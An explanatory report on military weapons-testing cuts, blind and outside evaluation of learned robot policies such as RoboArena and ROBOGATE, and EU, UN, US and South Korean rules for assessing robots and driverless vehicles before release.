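Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30, keep only one senior executive, and end its contractors' support within seven days. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports these details from an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal spending for Congress.

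| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised civilian posts | 126 | 30 ordered |
| Posts in September 2025 | – | 45 |
| Programmes under oversight | 265 (fiscal 2024) | 173 (fiscal 2025) |

The cuts did not account for all the programmes that left the list. Some had finished testing, others had merged or ended, and the office decided that some no longer needed oversight. But the list had stayed between 237 and 266 programmes for the previous four years. Dividing the list by the number of posts gives about two programmes per post before the cuts and almost four at the September level. Staff told the GAO that they had taken on weapons outside their background and that the office lacked expertise in electronic warfare. Such a shortage would matter for uncrewed boats, since an enemy will try to jam their radio links.

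Hegseth's memo projected savings of $300 million a year and said the changes would improve "lethality, readiness, and efficiency". In November 2025 he said of his wider policy, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." A serious argument for this is that troops who wait years for a perfect weapon may have to fight without it. Ukraine has used cheap, mostly remote-controlled boats to great effect in the Black Sea, and early use can also expose faults that no test range would.

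Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, called the cuts "reckless and damaging". The GAO concluded that they make it more likely that troops will receive weapons with undocumented shortcomings, but it did not identify a case where this had happened. Gabe Murphy of Taxpayers for Common Sense, a group that campaigns against wasteful spending, argues in Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) that cutting the office will cost more than it saves. The projected saving is about 0.02% of the $1.5 trillion that the Department has proposed to spend in 2027, so repairing a single flaw that the office would have caught could cost as much as the cuts save.

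Hegseth's argument supports testing faster, and perhaps accepting more known faults, but not knowing less about them. A commander can work around a boat's flaw at sea only if somebody has found and recorded it.

The cuts matter most for weapons that the Pentagon buys through fast routes such as the middle tier of acquisition, which skips some of the usual steps. In fiscal 2024 DOT&E received $10.6 million to expand its oversight of such projects, but by February 2026 it was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110. Its staff warned the GAO that the services could use fast routes to avoid tests that the law requires. The directive still requires the services to test weapons bought this way, but DOT&E does not have to approve the test plans for the other 95 or so projects. Some of the directive's retesting rules also take effect only "as directed by" DOT&E, so shrinking the office may weaken those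 rules even if their text stays the same.

### The reports that left public view

DOT&E sends Congress an annual report on the weapons it oversees and must by law publish it online. On 30 July 2026 the office's director, Amy Henninger, restricted access to 25 years of these unclassified reports. Readers now need a Common Access Card, which the Pentagon issues only after an FBI background check, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026).

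The Department said that adversaries could use AI to combine scattered details from the reports into a profile of American weaknesses. That risk is real for new reports, but it is a poor reason to hide the old ones, because anyone who wanted them has had up to 25 years to copy them. According to Lebanon24, some direct links to the files still worked after the Department removed the pages that led to them.

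Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross demanded an explanation in August, writing that the public reports help ensure that the military fixes critical faults before they injure or kill service members. Warren added that Henninger had promised at her nomination hearing to keep the public informed "to the maximum extent possible". Officials had also removed the reports briefly after the attacks of 11 September 2001, though news organisations still got paper copies. The Biden administration later tried to restrict them but gave way to public pressure.

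Congress can still receive the testers' reports, but outside engineers can no longer compare them with a maker's claims. A company that builds both military and civilian boats can also more easily keep a bad result from its other customers.

### Who will test the next uncrewed boats

On 30 September 2026 Hegseth created Project Agincourt, a plan to prepare a military command for autonomous warfare by October 2027. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* reports that one Pentagon office would handle technology development and developmental testing, while a joint task force would handle operational testing, training and deployment. A Senate bill would give a similar command its own authority to run operational tests.

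A command that has to work beside these boats has good reason to want honest results, and its sailors may notice problems that a visiting inspector would miss. But its leaders would also be responsible for getting the boats into service, so a failed test would count against them. DOT&E could still check those tests if it put the boats on its oversight list and had enough staff.

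## Blind and outside testing of robots run by learned models

Hegseth's cuts raised the question of who should judge a military robot. When a learned policy controls the robot, even a judge everyone trusts may get different results when repeating a test. Researchers who compare these policies have therefore gone further with blind testing than any of the companies or agencies in the earlier cases. But they mainly test whether the robot does its job, and a safety reviewer can learn much less from their methods about whether it could hurt someone.

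### Why a single run settles little

A learned policy receives camera images and an instruction, and calculates the robot's next short movement. The most general kind, a vision-language-action model, accepts instructions in everyday words. Many of these policies start each calculation from random numbers, so the same scene can lead to slightly different movements. If the gripper ends up a centimetre further left in one run than in another, the next camera image differs too, and the robot's movements in the two runs become increasingly different.

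Suppose policy A completes a task 70% of the time and policy B 50% of the time. If each runs once, A succeeds and B fails in 35% of cases, B succeeds and A fails in 15%, and both succeed or both fail in the other 50%. The worse policy therefore wins 30% of the comparisons that produce a winner.

Small changes in the scene or the wording of instructions can matter even more. Kim (2026), in *ROBOGATE*, cites research on LIBERO, a popular simulated test. Models that scored above 90% on it fell almost to zero when researchers moved the objects or reworded the instructions, apparently because the models had memorised movements and layouts. The humanoid that thrashed on its crane was in a situation far from its training, but some learned policies fail when an object is simply moved. *RoboLab* (2026), another simulated test, keeps the scene and the goal the same while making the instruction gradually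 vaguer.

### How RoboArena hides the policies

RoboArena compares policies on real robot arms at several universities. In its first round, evaluators at seven institutions made 612 comparisons between seven policies (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, *RoboArena*, 2025). Every site used the same kind of robot, a seven-jointed Franka arm with a two-fingered gripper, on a movable table.

The evaluator asks a central server for two policies. The server picks them at random and gives the evaluator only their network addresses. The evaluator then arranges some objects, writes an instruction, and runs one policy after the other from closely matched starting positions. Finally, the evaluator scores each policy's progress from 0 to 100, chooses the better one, and writes down the reason.

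In 11% of comparisons, the evaluator's preference did not match the scores. In one of these, both policies closed a drawer most of the way, but one went straight to it while the other first moved towards some plastic food. The evaluator gave them equal scores but preferred the direct one.

The evaluators, who may work in another city, make up their own tasks on the day of the test, so a developer can't prepare a policy for those tasks in advance. This fixes one weakness of the German panel's trials, in which the project teams proposed the metrics for their own robots.

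Developers run their policies on their own servers, which receive the camera images and instructions from every run. This lets companies enter models without handing them over, but a developer could also watch the tests or change the model between them. A team that both enters a policy and evaluates others could check whether its server is busy to find out when its own policy is being tested. Atreya and colleagues call the procedure double-blind, but for such a team the blinding depends partly on trusting it not to check.

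New policies must first pass a safety check, in which a trained evaluator runs them on a few tasks, ready to intervene. The stated purpose is to keep the policies from damaging the robot. Atreya and colleagues do not describe exclusion zones or emergency stops at the seven sites.

The strongest of the seven policies still moved when an evaluator told it to do nothing. This finding comes from a report that a language model compiled from the evaluators' notes, so it needs checking against the video. It is plausible, though, because developers train these policies mostly on demonstrations in which the arm moves. Anyone near such a robot should have a stop button and not rely on telling it to stop.

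### From preferences to a ranking

Atreya and colleagues start from the Bradley-Terry model, a standard way of turning pairwise results into a ranking. It gives each policy an ability θ, and the chance that A beats B depends only on the difference:

P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + e^(−(θ_A − θ_B)))

Suppose A wins 15 of 20 comparisons with B, and B wins 12 of 20 with C. The odds are 3 to 1 for A over B and 1.5 to 1 for B over C, so the differences in ability are ln 3 ≈ 1.10 and ln 1.5 ≈ 0.41. Adding them puts A 1.50 above C. The model predicts that A will beat C about 82% of the time, although the two have never been compared directly.

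This assumes that every comparison is equally informative. But on an easy task that A completes 95% of the time and B 90%, A succeeds where B fails in only 9.5% of cases. On a harder task, with rates of 60% and 40%, that happens in 36% of cases. Atreya and colleagues therefore sort the comparisons into hidden categories, and estimate how difficult each category is and how well each policy suits it:

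P(A beats B) = Σₜ νₜ · σ(θ_A + ψ_A,t − τₜ) · [1 − σ(θ_B + ψ_B,t − τₜ)]

Here νₜ is the share of comparisons in category t, τₜ is the difficulty of that category, ψ is each policy's adjustment for it, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). Each term is the chance that A completes a task from that category and B does not.

The default setting has 60 categories, so seven policies require 420 adjustments, estimated from 612 comparisons. A penalty on large adjustments limits the risk of fitting chance results, but the overall ranking is more reliable than any claim about a single category.

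### RoboArena against a fixed test

Atreya and colleagues checked the ranking against a better one. After each comparison, evaluators ran the other five policies on the same task, for 4,284 runs in all. The average progress scores from these runs gave the reference ranking. The researchers also used a conventional test from earlier research, with 17 set tasks and 44 runs per policy.

RoboArena's ranking matched the reference more closely than the conventional test's did, and about 100 comparisons were enough for a good match. But the reference used the same tasks, sites and evaluators as RoboArena, which gave RoboArena an advantage. The result shows that 17 set tasks poorly predict performance across hundreds of improvised ones. It leaves open which ranking would be more accurate in a factory or kitchen that neither test covered.

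Freely chosen tasks also make it hard to tell why a policy does badly. If it does badly in a dim room, the objects and the instruction probably differed there too. Atreya and colleagues accept this, and suggest using smaller controlled tests alongside RoboArena.

The organisers were not entirely outsiders either. Karl Pertsch, one of RoboArena's lead authors, was also the first author of the paper that introduced the strongest policy. Such overlap is a good reason to blind the evaluators, because blinding protects the result from unintended favouritism.

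### Manipulation of the rankings in 2026

RoboArena has grown since then. Claru's *RoboArena Dataset Snapshot* (2026) lists 3,883 evaluation sessions and 10,783 runs by 17 July 2026. *AnyRank* (2026), a paper on comparing policies with fewer tests, ranks 15 RoboArena policies.

Evaluators earn credits by running comparisons and spend them on tests of their own policies. This keeps the system supplied with volunteers, but it also means that competitors judge one another. In *Benchmark manipulation allegations on RoboArena* (June 2026), Pertsch reported some evidence of manipulation and said the organisers had taken steps to protect the benchmark.

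Some teams often failed to complete the evaluations assigned to them, according to the blog post *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?*. The post does not explain how this affected the scores, but unfinished tests can easily distort a ranking. If a policy wins half its comparisons and its developers abandon four in ten of those it is losing, only 30 losses are recorded for every 50 wins. The win rate then rises from 50% to 62.5%, even though every recorded result is genuine.

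The leaderboard now marks policies with few results, so readers can see which scores are uncertain. The marks would not reveal that somebody had removed the losses from a policy that still had many results. Atreya and colleagues warned in 2025 that they had not tested the system against dishonest evaluators.

### Toyota's blind trials in its own laboratory

Toyota Research Institute ran its own blind trials for *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025). It compared large behaviour models, which are learned policies trained on many tasks at once, with policies trained for a single task. It found that the broader training made the robots more successful and let them learn new tasks from less data.

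The people running the robot did not know which policy was controlling it, and the policies ran in random order. An operator who knows which policy is running and hopes the new model will win may put a mug where it is slightly easier to grasp. If one policy runs all morning and the other all afternoon, a change in daylight or a worn gripper pad can look like a difference in skill.

The real-robot trials ran each policy 50 times on each task. If two policies succeed in 80% and 60% of their runs, the gap is 20 percentage points and its standard error, the typical size of the chance error, is about 9 points, so the gap is probably real. With rates of 80% and 70%, chance could easily explain the difference. Even if a policy had no failures in 50 runs, its true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 5.8%, which is far too high for a robot that could injure somebody when it fails.

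Toyota's staff still chose the tasks, trained both the new models and the policies they were compared with, and decided what to publish. Blinding cannot show whether a laboratory has chosen tasks that suit its own model, because even an honest scorer marks only the tasks the laboratory sets.

The same problem affects NVIDIA's RoboLab leaderboard. NVIDIA's staff run all the evaluations, which makes it hard for outsiders to cheat, but an NVIDIA model recently took first place. It may well be the best model, but a customer would have more reason to believe that if somebody else had set the tasks.

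### Butter-Bench and the robot that could not recharge

In 2025 Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, used language models to control a robot vacuum cleaner in a test called Butter-Bench. Each model chose where to go and what to do next, and the robot's ordinary software drove the wheels. Andon Labs was an outside evaluator because it had not made the models, but it designed the tasks, built the connection to the robot and scored the results itself.

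The robot's job was to deliver butter to someone in an office. Separate tasks tested whether the model could find the delivery, work out which bag held the butter, notice that the recipient had moved, and wait for confirmation before leaving. The best language model scored 40%. People who did the same tasks by controlling the same robot averaged 95%, so its hardware can't explain most of the gap. The models had particular trouble planning multi-step routes and understanding what the person needed.

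In one run controlled by Claude Sonnet 3.5, the robot's battery was low and it could not dock to recharge. The model wrote increasingly theatrical log entries, declaring an existential crisis and joking about an exorcism. Many news sites reported this as a robot having a breakdown.

The log does not show that the model felt distress or that the robot drove dangerously. Language models learn from text that includes many stories about failing robots, and a long series of failed attempts may have led this one to write in that style. This was one episode with one model, and a newer model that Andon Labs put in a similar position did not react the same way.

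But the text still counts as unexpected behaviour, and it exposed a design fault. A flat battery and a broken charger are ordinary events, yet the robot had no simple rule to stop after a few failed attempts and call a person. The result was harmless for a vacuum cleaner, but on a heavier machine engineers should put that rule in ordinary software outside the language model.

Language models have improved a great deal since then, though the evidence from 2026 comes from a different test. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra control simulated robots on a set of manipulation tasks. It came first among 43 systems, but with a success rate of only 22.5%:

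| Type of task | GPT-6 Astra | DM0.5, the best specialised policy overall |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 22.5% | 19.3% |
| Open | 31.0% | 2.1% |
| Precision | 4.0% | 16.8% |
| Long sequences | 8.3% | 19.5% |

A general language model can therefore now compete with policies built for robots, at least in simulation. These scores can't be compared with Butter-Bench's, because the tasks and robots differ and there is no human score for reference. *RoboDojo* (2026), which introduced the tasks, also has a real-robot version in which people operate the robots remotely as a reference. As in Butter-Bench, this helps separate the limits of the hardware from those of the policy.

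### Is real-world safety testing unsafe by definition?

Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* that testing a robot's safety in the real world is "unsafe by definition", as well as slow and costly. They conclude that the safety case (the argument and evidence that a robot is safe enough to use) must rely on what they call offline evaluation. Generalist robots carry out almost any instruction, so they can cause harm in more ways than anyone could list. For example, a robot told to clean a kitchen might mix bleach with ammonia.

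A contained trial can provoke dangerous behaviour without exposing anybody to it, as the German panel did when it drove a litter robot into measuring devices. A tester can fill bottles labelled bleach and ammonia with water and see whether the robot mixes them, or use a doll to see whether it would hand a whole blueberry to a one-year-old. These stand-ins have limits, since a policy that recognises the doll as a toy may behave differently with a child.

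A household robot would need about 3,000 runs without a failure in every kind of kitchen, task and family to support a claim that it fails less than once in 1,000 runs. No laboratory can do that many runs with real machines, so most of the variations have to be tested in simulation.

The proposal is also less radical than it sounds, because its examples of offline evaluation include a limited number of statistically planned trials on real hardware, as well as written question-and-answer tests and simulation. It also recommends combining large simulated tests with small physical ones. In practice, it mainly argues against learning about dangers from accidents in service, and contained trials fit that argument well.

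### ROBOGATE's search for failures

Kim's ROBOGATE, a tool from the South Korean company AgentAI, searches for the conditions in which a simulated robot arm fails to pick up an object and put it down. It varies eight conditions, including the object's weight and size, how slippery it is and how many obstacles surround it.

The first stage spreads 10,000 runs evenly across these conditions. The program then divides the range of each continuous condition into ten parts and keeps those in which the robot succeeded between 30% and 70% of the time. A second stage puts another 10,000 runs in those parts. This is sensible because a tester learns little from runs that almost always succeed or fail.

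ROBOGATE's results strongly support searching for failures, because a team that ran only the fixed scenarios would have missed many of them. A scripted controller, an ordinary program with no learned policy, completed all 68 fixed scenarios on a Franka arm but succeeded in only 33.3% of the evenly spread runs on the same kind of arm.

The benefit of the second stage is less clear. A statistical model that predicts failures improved from 0.754 to 0.780, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But Kim gives the same 0.754 for both 10,000 and 20,000 evenly spread runs, so readers can't tell whether the gain came from where the extra runs were placed or from their number.

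Kim also derives a formula for the friction μ at which the arm succeeds half the time with an object of mass m, in kilograms:

μ = (1.469 + 0.419m)/(3.691 − 1.400m)

For a 1 kg object this gives 0.82, but Kim's text gives 0.62. An engineer who used the lower number would accept objects that are too slippery. Even at the correct value, half the attempts fail, so it would be a poor limit for everyday use.

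### A perfect score in one simulator and none in another

Kim ran seven learned policies through the 68 fixed scenarios, counting two versions of NVIDIA's GR00T N1.6 separately, but did not use the two-stage search on them. None of the policies completed any scenario. One of the GR00T versions had scored 97.65% on LIBERO, which runs in a different simulator. Kim concludes that a high score on an academic test does not show that a robot is ready for industry.

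That conclusion is right, but the experiment proves it less clearly than it appears from the scores. The two tests differed in their objects, layouts and camera views as well as in the simulator. A shared fault could also explain why seven very different entries all scored zero. The same conversion turned every model's output into arm movements, and a wrong scale there could make them all miss. The scripted controller's perfect score doesn't rule this out, because a script can work without interpreting camera images.

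ROBOGATE also gives a readiness score out of 100. The GR00T version that never picked anything up got 49, partly because it finished quickly and hit nothing, while the scripted controller got 76 for completing every scenario. ROBOGATE's pass-or-fail rule would still have rejected the GR00T model, but a buyer who looked only at the score might think the model was halfway to being ready.

None of these tests used a real robot. Kim plans 500 physical runs to check the predictions. Until then, a failure that ROBOGATE finds is a good candidate for a contained trial, but a pass is weak evidence that the real arm will work as intended.

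### How much simulated runs add to real ones

The simplest way to combine simulated and physical tests is to run the same scenarios in both, measure the difference, and use it to correct the result of a much larger simulated test. Suppose a robot succeeds in 90% of 10,000 simulated runs. In 50 scenarios that the team also tests physically, it succeeds 44 times in simulation and 35 times in reality. The simulated success rate is 18 percentage points too high in those scenarios, so the corrected estimate for the larger test is 72%.

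How much this helps depends on how often the two agree about individual scenarios. In this example the real success rate is 70%, and 50 real runs alone would give a standard error of about 6.5 points:

| Scenarios in which simulation and reality disagree | Standard error after correction | Equivalent number of real runs |
|---|---|---|
| 11 of 50 | 6.1 points | About 56 |
| 2 of 50 | 2.8 points | About 270 |

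With the poor simulator, 10,000 simulated runs are worth about six real ones, compared with more than 200 for the good simulator. A team therefore has to use real runs to find out how good its simulator is.

Findings differ on how well current simulators predict real-world performance. NVIDIA reports that policies rank in RoboLab much as they do in RoboArena's real-world tests. *AnyRank* finds that simulators and video world models, which generate the camera images a robot's movements would produce, only weakly predict real performance in RoboArena and in the Toyota institute's trials.

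Both could be right. In the RoboArena data, *AnyRank* finds a high overall correlation that depends on one very weak policy, and little agreement on how the other policies rank. The weakest policy in NVIDIA's table appears to be the same one. Almost any test can pick out a policy that hardly works, but buyers usually need to choose between policies that perform similarly. Twenty real runs per policy did not reliably rank the remaining policies either, so the problem isn't unique to simulation.

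### Scoring success instead of injury

Most of these tests record whether the robot did its job. In *RoboEval*, Wang, Ung and colleagues (2025) criticise robot evaluations for reducing performance to counts of outcomes, and add measures of how the robot behaves during the task. In such counts, a robot that places a cup gently and one that slams it down are both successes. Two policies with the same 90% success rate can also carry very different risks if one fails by missing the cup and the other by throwing it.

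RoboArena's preferences capture some of this, but they may also lead to higher rankings for riskier policies. Evaluators sometimes preferred a policy because it moved faster or more confidently. That is reasonable when the table is empty, but a faster arm would hit a person's hand harder, so the higher-ranked policy could be more dangerous.

ROBOGATE counts every contact with something other than the target object equally as a collision, whether the arm brushes a box or strikes it at full speed. Sinha and colleagues ask for measures that grade failures by severity. For a robot arm, that would mean recording at least the speed and force of each contact, what the arm hit, and whether a person could have been there.

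Researchers could start with existing runs. RoboArena stores the camera images and movement commands from every session, so an outside team could review thousands of sessions and count hard impacts, dropped objects and sudden movements beyond the table. The team could then compare how often each policy does something dangerous, which the current rankings do not show. It could not calculate an injury rate without knowing how often people would be within reach.

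## Laws that require an outside assessment before release

RoboArena is voluntary, but some laws require an outside assessment before release. These laws apply to fewer robots than their titles suggest. In the European Union, a maker needs an assessment by an outside body if it relies on certain kinds of learned software to protect people, or if it wants approval for a driverless vehicle. South Korea requires a certificate for robots that use pavements. The United States lets vehicle makers certify their own vehicles.

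### When EU machinery law requires an outside body

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. It covers almost any powered machine with a moving part, including most robots in factories, warehouses and shops. It excludes military machines, motor vehicles that need their own approval, machines built for temporary research use in laboratories, and household appliances that fall under EU electrical or radio law. A robot vacuum cleaner probably counts as an appliance, but it is less clear whether a household humanoid does.

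The law governs sale and first real use, so it does not regulate a maker's own contained trials. At a trade fair, a maker may also demonstrate a robot that does not comply yet, if a clear sign discloses this and the organisers protect the people watching.

Before selling a machine, the maker must complete a conformity assessment, the procedure that shows it meets the legal requirements. For some products this involves a notified body, an outside organisation that a national government has authorised to assess them. Two lists in the regulation determine when:

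| Product | Examples | Who assesses it |
|---|---|---|
| Annex I, Part A | Safety components and built-in safety systems with "self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning | Always a notified body |
| Annex I, Part B | Devices that detect people, logic units for safety functions, circular saws | The maker alone if it fully applies suitable harmonised standards, otherwise a notified body |
| Anything else | Most complete robots | The maker alone |

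A harmonised standard is a European standard that the European Commission has accepted as a way of meeting the law.

Whether a robot needs an outside assessment depends almost entirely on how it protects people, rather than on how it does its job. If a humanoid walks and lifts boxes under a learned policy, but an ordinary safety controller cuts the motors when somebody opens the gate to its workcell, the maker may assess the whole robot itself because machine learning plays no part in the safety function. If the same robot works without a fence and relies on a trained camera system to stop before it hits anyone, a notified body probably has to assess the camera system, though the compulsory check does not extend to the rest of the robot.

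It is unclear whether a learned balance policy counts as a safety function. A maker could argue that the policy is just how the robot walks, and an assessor could reply that nothing else keeps a heavy machine from falling on somebody. The regulation defines a safety function as one that serves a protective measure and whose failure could increase a risk, and either view could fit that definition. ISO 25785-1, the standard for balancing robots, is still a draft, so it cannot settle the question yet.

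### What "self-evolving behaviour" means

The regulation does not define this term. It could cover only systems that keep learning after they are sold, or it could also cover a neural network that the maker trains once and then freezes, which is how most companies use machine learning.

Intertek (2025) argues for the wider meaning. It says the danger comes from behaviour that emerged during training and that nobody can fully predict, whether or not training has stopped. Intertek sells assessments, so it would gain customers if authorities agreed.

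The regulation's wording better fits the narrower meaning, which excludes frozen networks. It requires makers to consider hazards that may arise over the machine's life as an "intended evolution" of its behaviour, and a frozen network does not evolve. The purpose of Part A fits the wider meaning, which includes frozen networks. One reason for putting a product on that list is uncertainty about how to assess the risks of a new technology, and a frozen detector that misses people in wheelchairs raises that problem. A cautious maker should plan for the wider meaning, because a maker that wrongly assumes the narrower one could have to stop selling the robot until a notified body has examined it.

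Industry associations asked for more time in their *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity and AI-related provisions* (2025), arguing that companies might interpret the new requirements differently. ETUC, the European trade union confederation, opposed the delay. It said the associations wanted to postpone outside assessment of AI systems until at least 24 months after an official guide had dealt with the topic. The complaint about unclear wording is fair, but the proposed delay had no fixed end, because the 24 months would have started only once the guide was ready.

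Officials were still drafting the guide in April 2026, according to the Machinery Expert Group's *Draft MEG meeting minutes* (2026). The consultancy IBF Solutions (2026) lists four topics in the first chapters, including seating, vibration and the safety of control systems. Self-evolving behaviour does not appear in any of the titles.

### What the notified body does, and who pays

The maker of a Part A product can choose to have the notified body examine a representative specimen, approve the maker's whole quality system, or check every machine individually. The first option, called EU type-examination, is closest to the outside reviews in the earlier cases.

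The maker applies to one notified body of its choice and declares that it has not applied to another. It submits a technical file that includes its risk assessment, drawings and test reports. For an autonomous machine that relies on sensor data for safety, the file also describes, where appropriate, the system's limits, the data it uses, and how the maker developed and validated the system. The notified body studies the file, examines a specimen of the machine and carries out "appropriate examinations and tests", or has another laboratory do so.

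The word "appropriate" leaves the number of runs to the assessor, so two notified bodies could issue the same certificate based on very different amounts of evidence.

The regulation sets some requirements that a tester can check directly. A self-evolving control system must not make the machine act outside its defined task and movement space. The emergency stop must work in every operating mode and must not create additional risks, which is hard to achieve for a humanoid that falls when its power goes off. The regulation does not require an emergency stop if it would not reduce the risk.

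Makers pay the notified bodies, which must consider the needs of small companies when they set their fees. These bodies must follow rules much like those for Type A inspection bodies, and they also may not do consultancy that could compromise their judgement. Their staff's pay may not depend on the number of assessments or the results.

The public learns little from the assessment. A buyer can see the notified body's number beside the CE mark, but the body may release its report only if the maker agrees. Governments and the Commission can ask for the certificate, the technical file and the examination results.

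A certificate lasts at most five years. If the maker changes the approved design in a way that could affect safety, it must tell the notified body and obtain an addition to the certificate.

### What the 2026 changes to EU AI law altered

Until July 2026, makers of AI safety components for machinery expected to have to comply with both the EU's machinery regulation and its AI Act. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, removed most of that overlap by moving machinery to a part of the AI Act under which only a few of the Act's articles apply.

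The omnibus did not change the machinery lists, the assessment procedures or the January 2027 date, although industry had wanted a postponement. Makers of self-evolving safety components therefore still need an assessment by a notified body. The Commission must now add AI requirements to the machinery regulation, and these must protect people as well as the AI Act would have. They must apply by 2 August 2028, so for about 18 months the outside assessment will not include them.

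*AI omnibus* (2026), by the technology trade association DIGITALEUROPE, welcomed the end of double assessment and claimed that a typical small or medium-sized company would save up to €600,000 in its first year. *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe’s workers* (2026), an opinion article in Social Europe, replied that AI increasingly does what mechanical safeguards once did, and that workers can die if it fails.

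Both can be right, since one assessment can protect people as well as two if it checks the same things. The critics' fears would come true if the Commission wrote weaker requirements or finished late. The delay is smaller than it looks, because the omnibus also postponed the AI Act's rules for AI in other regulated products to the same day in August 2028.

### How the EU approves a driverless vehicle

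EU Regulation 2022/1426 sets out how a maker obtains approval for a fully automated vehicle. A national approval authority, usually working with a technical service (an outside test organisation it has appointed), combines an audit with tests on a track and on public roads. The authority needs more than one kind of evidence even for a single hazard, such as a child stepping out from behind a parked van in front of a driverless shuttle.

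In the audit, the assessors read the maker's safety concept and examine how the company manages safety. They can ask whether the hazard list includes a child hidden from view, which speeds and gaps the engineers simulated, and who decided that the results were good enough. If the maker relies on simulation, the assessors also need evidence that its results match reality. An audit can cover thousands of situations, but it relies mostly on the maker's own records.

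On the track, testers move a dummy into the path of the real shuttle. They can repeat this at several speeds without endangering anyone, and check whether the brakes and sensors perform as the simulation predicted. But they have time to test only a few situations, which would not include a driver who arrives unannounced and double-parks.

Road tests reveal such surprises, but they are a poor way to show that serious accidents are rare. A regulator would need about 30 million hours without a fatal crash to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 10 million hours. A thousand shuttles driving day and night would take almost three and a half years to complete those hours. The road test can therefore expose clumsy driving and gaps in the hazard list, but the claim that serious accidents are rare has to rest on the audit and on reports after release.

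### The United Nations rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026 the UN's forum on vehicle rules, WP.29, adopted the first global rules for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The maker must run a safety management system and present a safety case showing that the driving system does not pose an unreasonable risk. S&P Global's *UN forum adopts global safety framework for automated driving systems* adds that the rules require monitoring after release and credible testing by methods such as simulation, track tests and real-world driving.

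WP.29 adopted two texts because its members approve vehicles in different ways. The UN Regulation suits countries where an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale and accepts other members' approvals. The Global Technical Regulation sets technical requirements but no approval procedure, so countries where manufacturers certify their own vehicles can also adopt it. *The UN GTR for ADS* (2026), an article by AUTOCRYPT, which sells vehicle security software, compares the two.

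UN Regulations normally take effect about half a year after adoption, so the rules for driverless cars would take effect around the start of 2027. Each country's traffic law still determines where the vehicles may drive. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, from the motoring federation FIA, supports the rules but calls them the beginning of an evolving framework rather than "definitive validation" of the technology.

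The UN Regulation covers cars, buses, lorries and light four-wheeled vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a service that tracks vehicle rules. Delivery robots have no category of their own, so a company cannot yet take a pavement robot through the UN process and expect other countries to accept the result. The expert groups concluded that delivery robots and urban shuttles might need a category later.

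### Self-certification in the United States

Carmakers in the United States certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards and can sell them without government approval. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can buy and test vehicles, investigate defects and order recalls. The federal standards have traditionally covered equipment such as brakes, lights and airbags, and have not included a test of how well software drives. Some states also require permits. California, for example, requires one before a company may test or operate driverless cars on public roads.

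This approach makes the company responsible from the start and lets it correct software quickly. It also means members of the public may be the first outsiders to encounter a new fault. European assessors look for faults before release, but they can miss some, and a certificate may give buyers more confidence than the evidence supports.

The American approach is more open in one respect. In 2021 NHTSA ordered companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving, and it later began publishing the reports. By contrast, a notified body's report on a European robot may never become public. The American reports still do not show how many near misses occurred or how far the cars drove.

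### South Korea's certificate for pavement robots

South Korea's requirement depends on where the robot drives. According to Smart City Korea's *Autonomous Outdoor Delivery Robots* (2023), an outdoor mobile robot with an operation safety certificate has the legal status of a pedestrian. It may deliver goods or patrol if it weighs at most 500 kg and travels no faster than 15 km/h. The certificate covers the robot itself, unlike the compulsory EU check, which covers only a robot's self-evolving safety system.

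These limits are generous for a machine among pedestrians. If a single robot could reach both at once, its energy of motion would be

½ × 500 × 4.17² ≈ 4,300 joules

That is about the energy of an 80 kg sprinter at full speed. With a half-second reaction time and braking of 2 m/s², the robot would need 6.4 m to stop, compared with 1.3 m at walking pace. A certificate is therefore much stronger evidence of safety if the testers ran the robot at top speed with a full load. Smart City Korea also promotes these robots as safe at night, on snow and in rain, so the certification tests ought to cover those conditions too.

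The legal basis is Article 40-2 of the country's act on promoting intelligent robots, and a 2025 ministry notice sets out the procedures and standards, according to TÜV Rheinland's *Procedures and Standards for Outdoor Mobile Robot Operation Safety Certification*.

ROBOTIS announced the first certificate on 31 January 2024, according to an article on the company's own site, *ROBOTIS, first in Korea to obtain safety certification for outdoor mobile robots* (Kim, 2024). Hyundai Motor obtained its first in June 2026, for a transport robot called MobED Pro. *HyundaiMotor’s Robot Hits the Streets* (Shin, 2026) reports that pedestrian crossings were still off limits and that Hyundai was expected to start in limited spaces. A delivery robot that is not allowed to cross the road can serve only a small area, such as a campus or a single block. The restriction is still a sensible way to begin because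 it keeps the robot away from turning cars.

### A delivery robot whose detector the maker retrains

A hypothetical delivery robot uses a trained camera system to stop for people. It has a European type-examination certificate for that system and a Korean certificate for use on pavements. The robot keeps stopping for snow-covered bins, so its maker retrains the detector on winter images.

The maker then runs both versions on 10,000 recorded encounters with people. The old detector missed 20 of them and the new one misses 12, which looks like a clear improvement. But only three people are among the misses of both versions. The new detector finds 17 whom the old one missed, and misses nine whom the old one found. If those nine were all using wheelchairs, the update has made the robot safer on average and more dangerous for wheelchair users. (These figures are invented, but retraining can easily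 have this effect.)

Both versions would pass an approval test that used a standing adult and a standing child. A reviewer would find the problem only by comparing the individual misses or adding a wheelchair to the test.

Under the machinery regulation, the result depends on how the new detector reaches the pavement:

| Situation | Likely legal result |
|---|---|
| The maker builds new robots with the retrained detector | The notified body must approve an addition to the certificate |
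| The maker sends a planned update to robots already in use | The update is not a "substantial modification", because the maker planned it |
| A delivery company retrains the detector itself, outside the maker's plans | The company may take on the maker's legal duties and need its own assessment |

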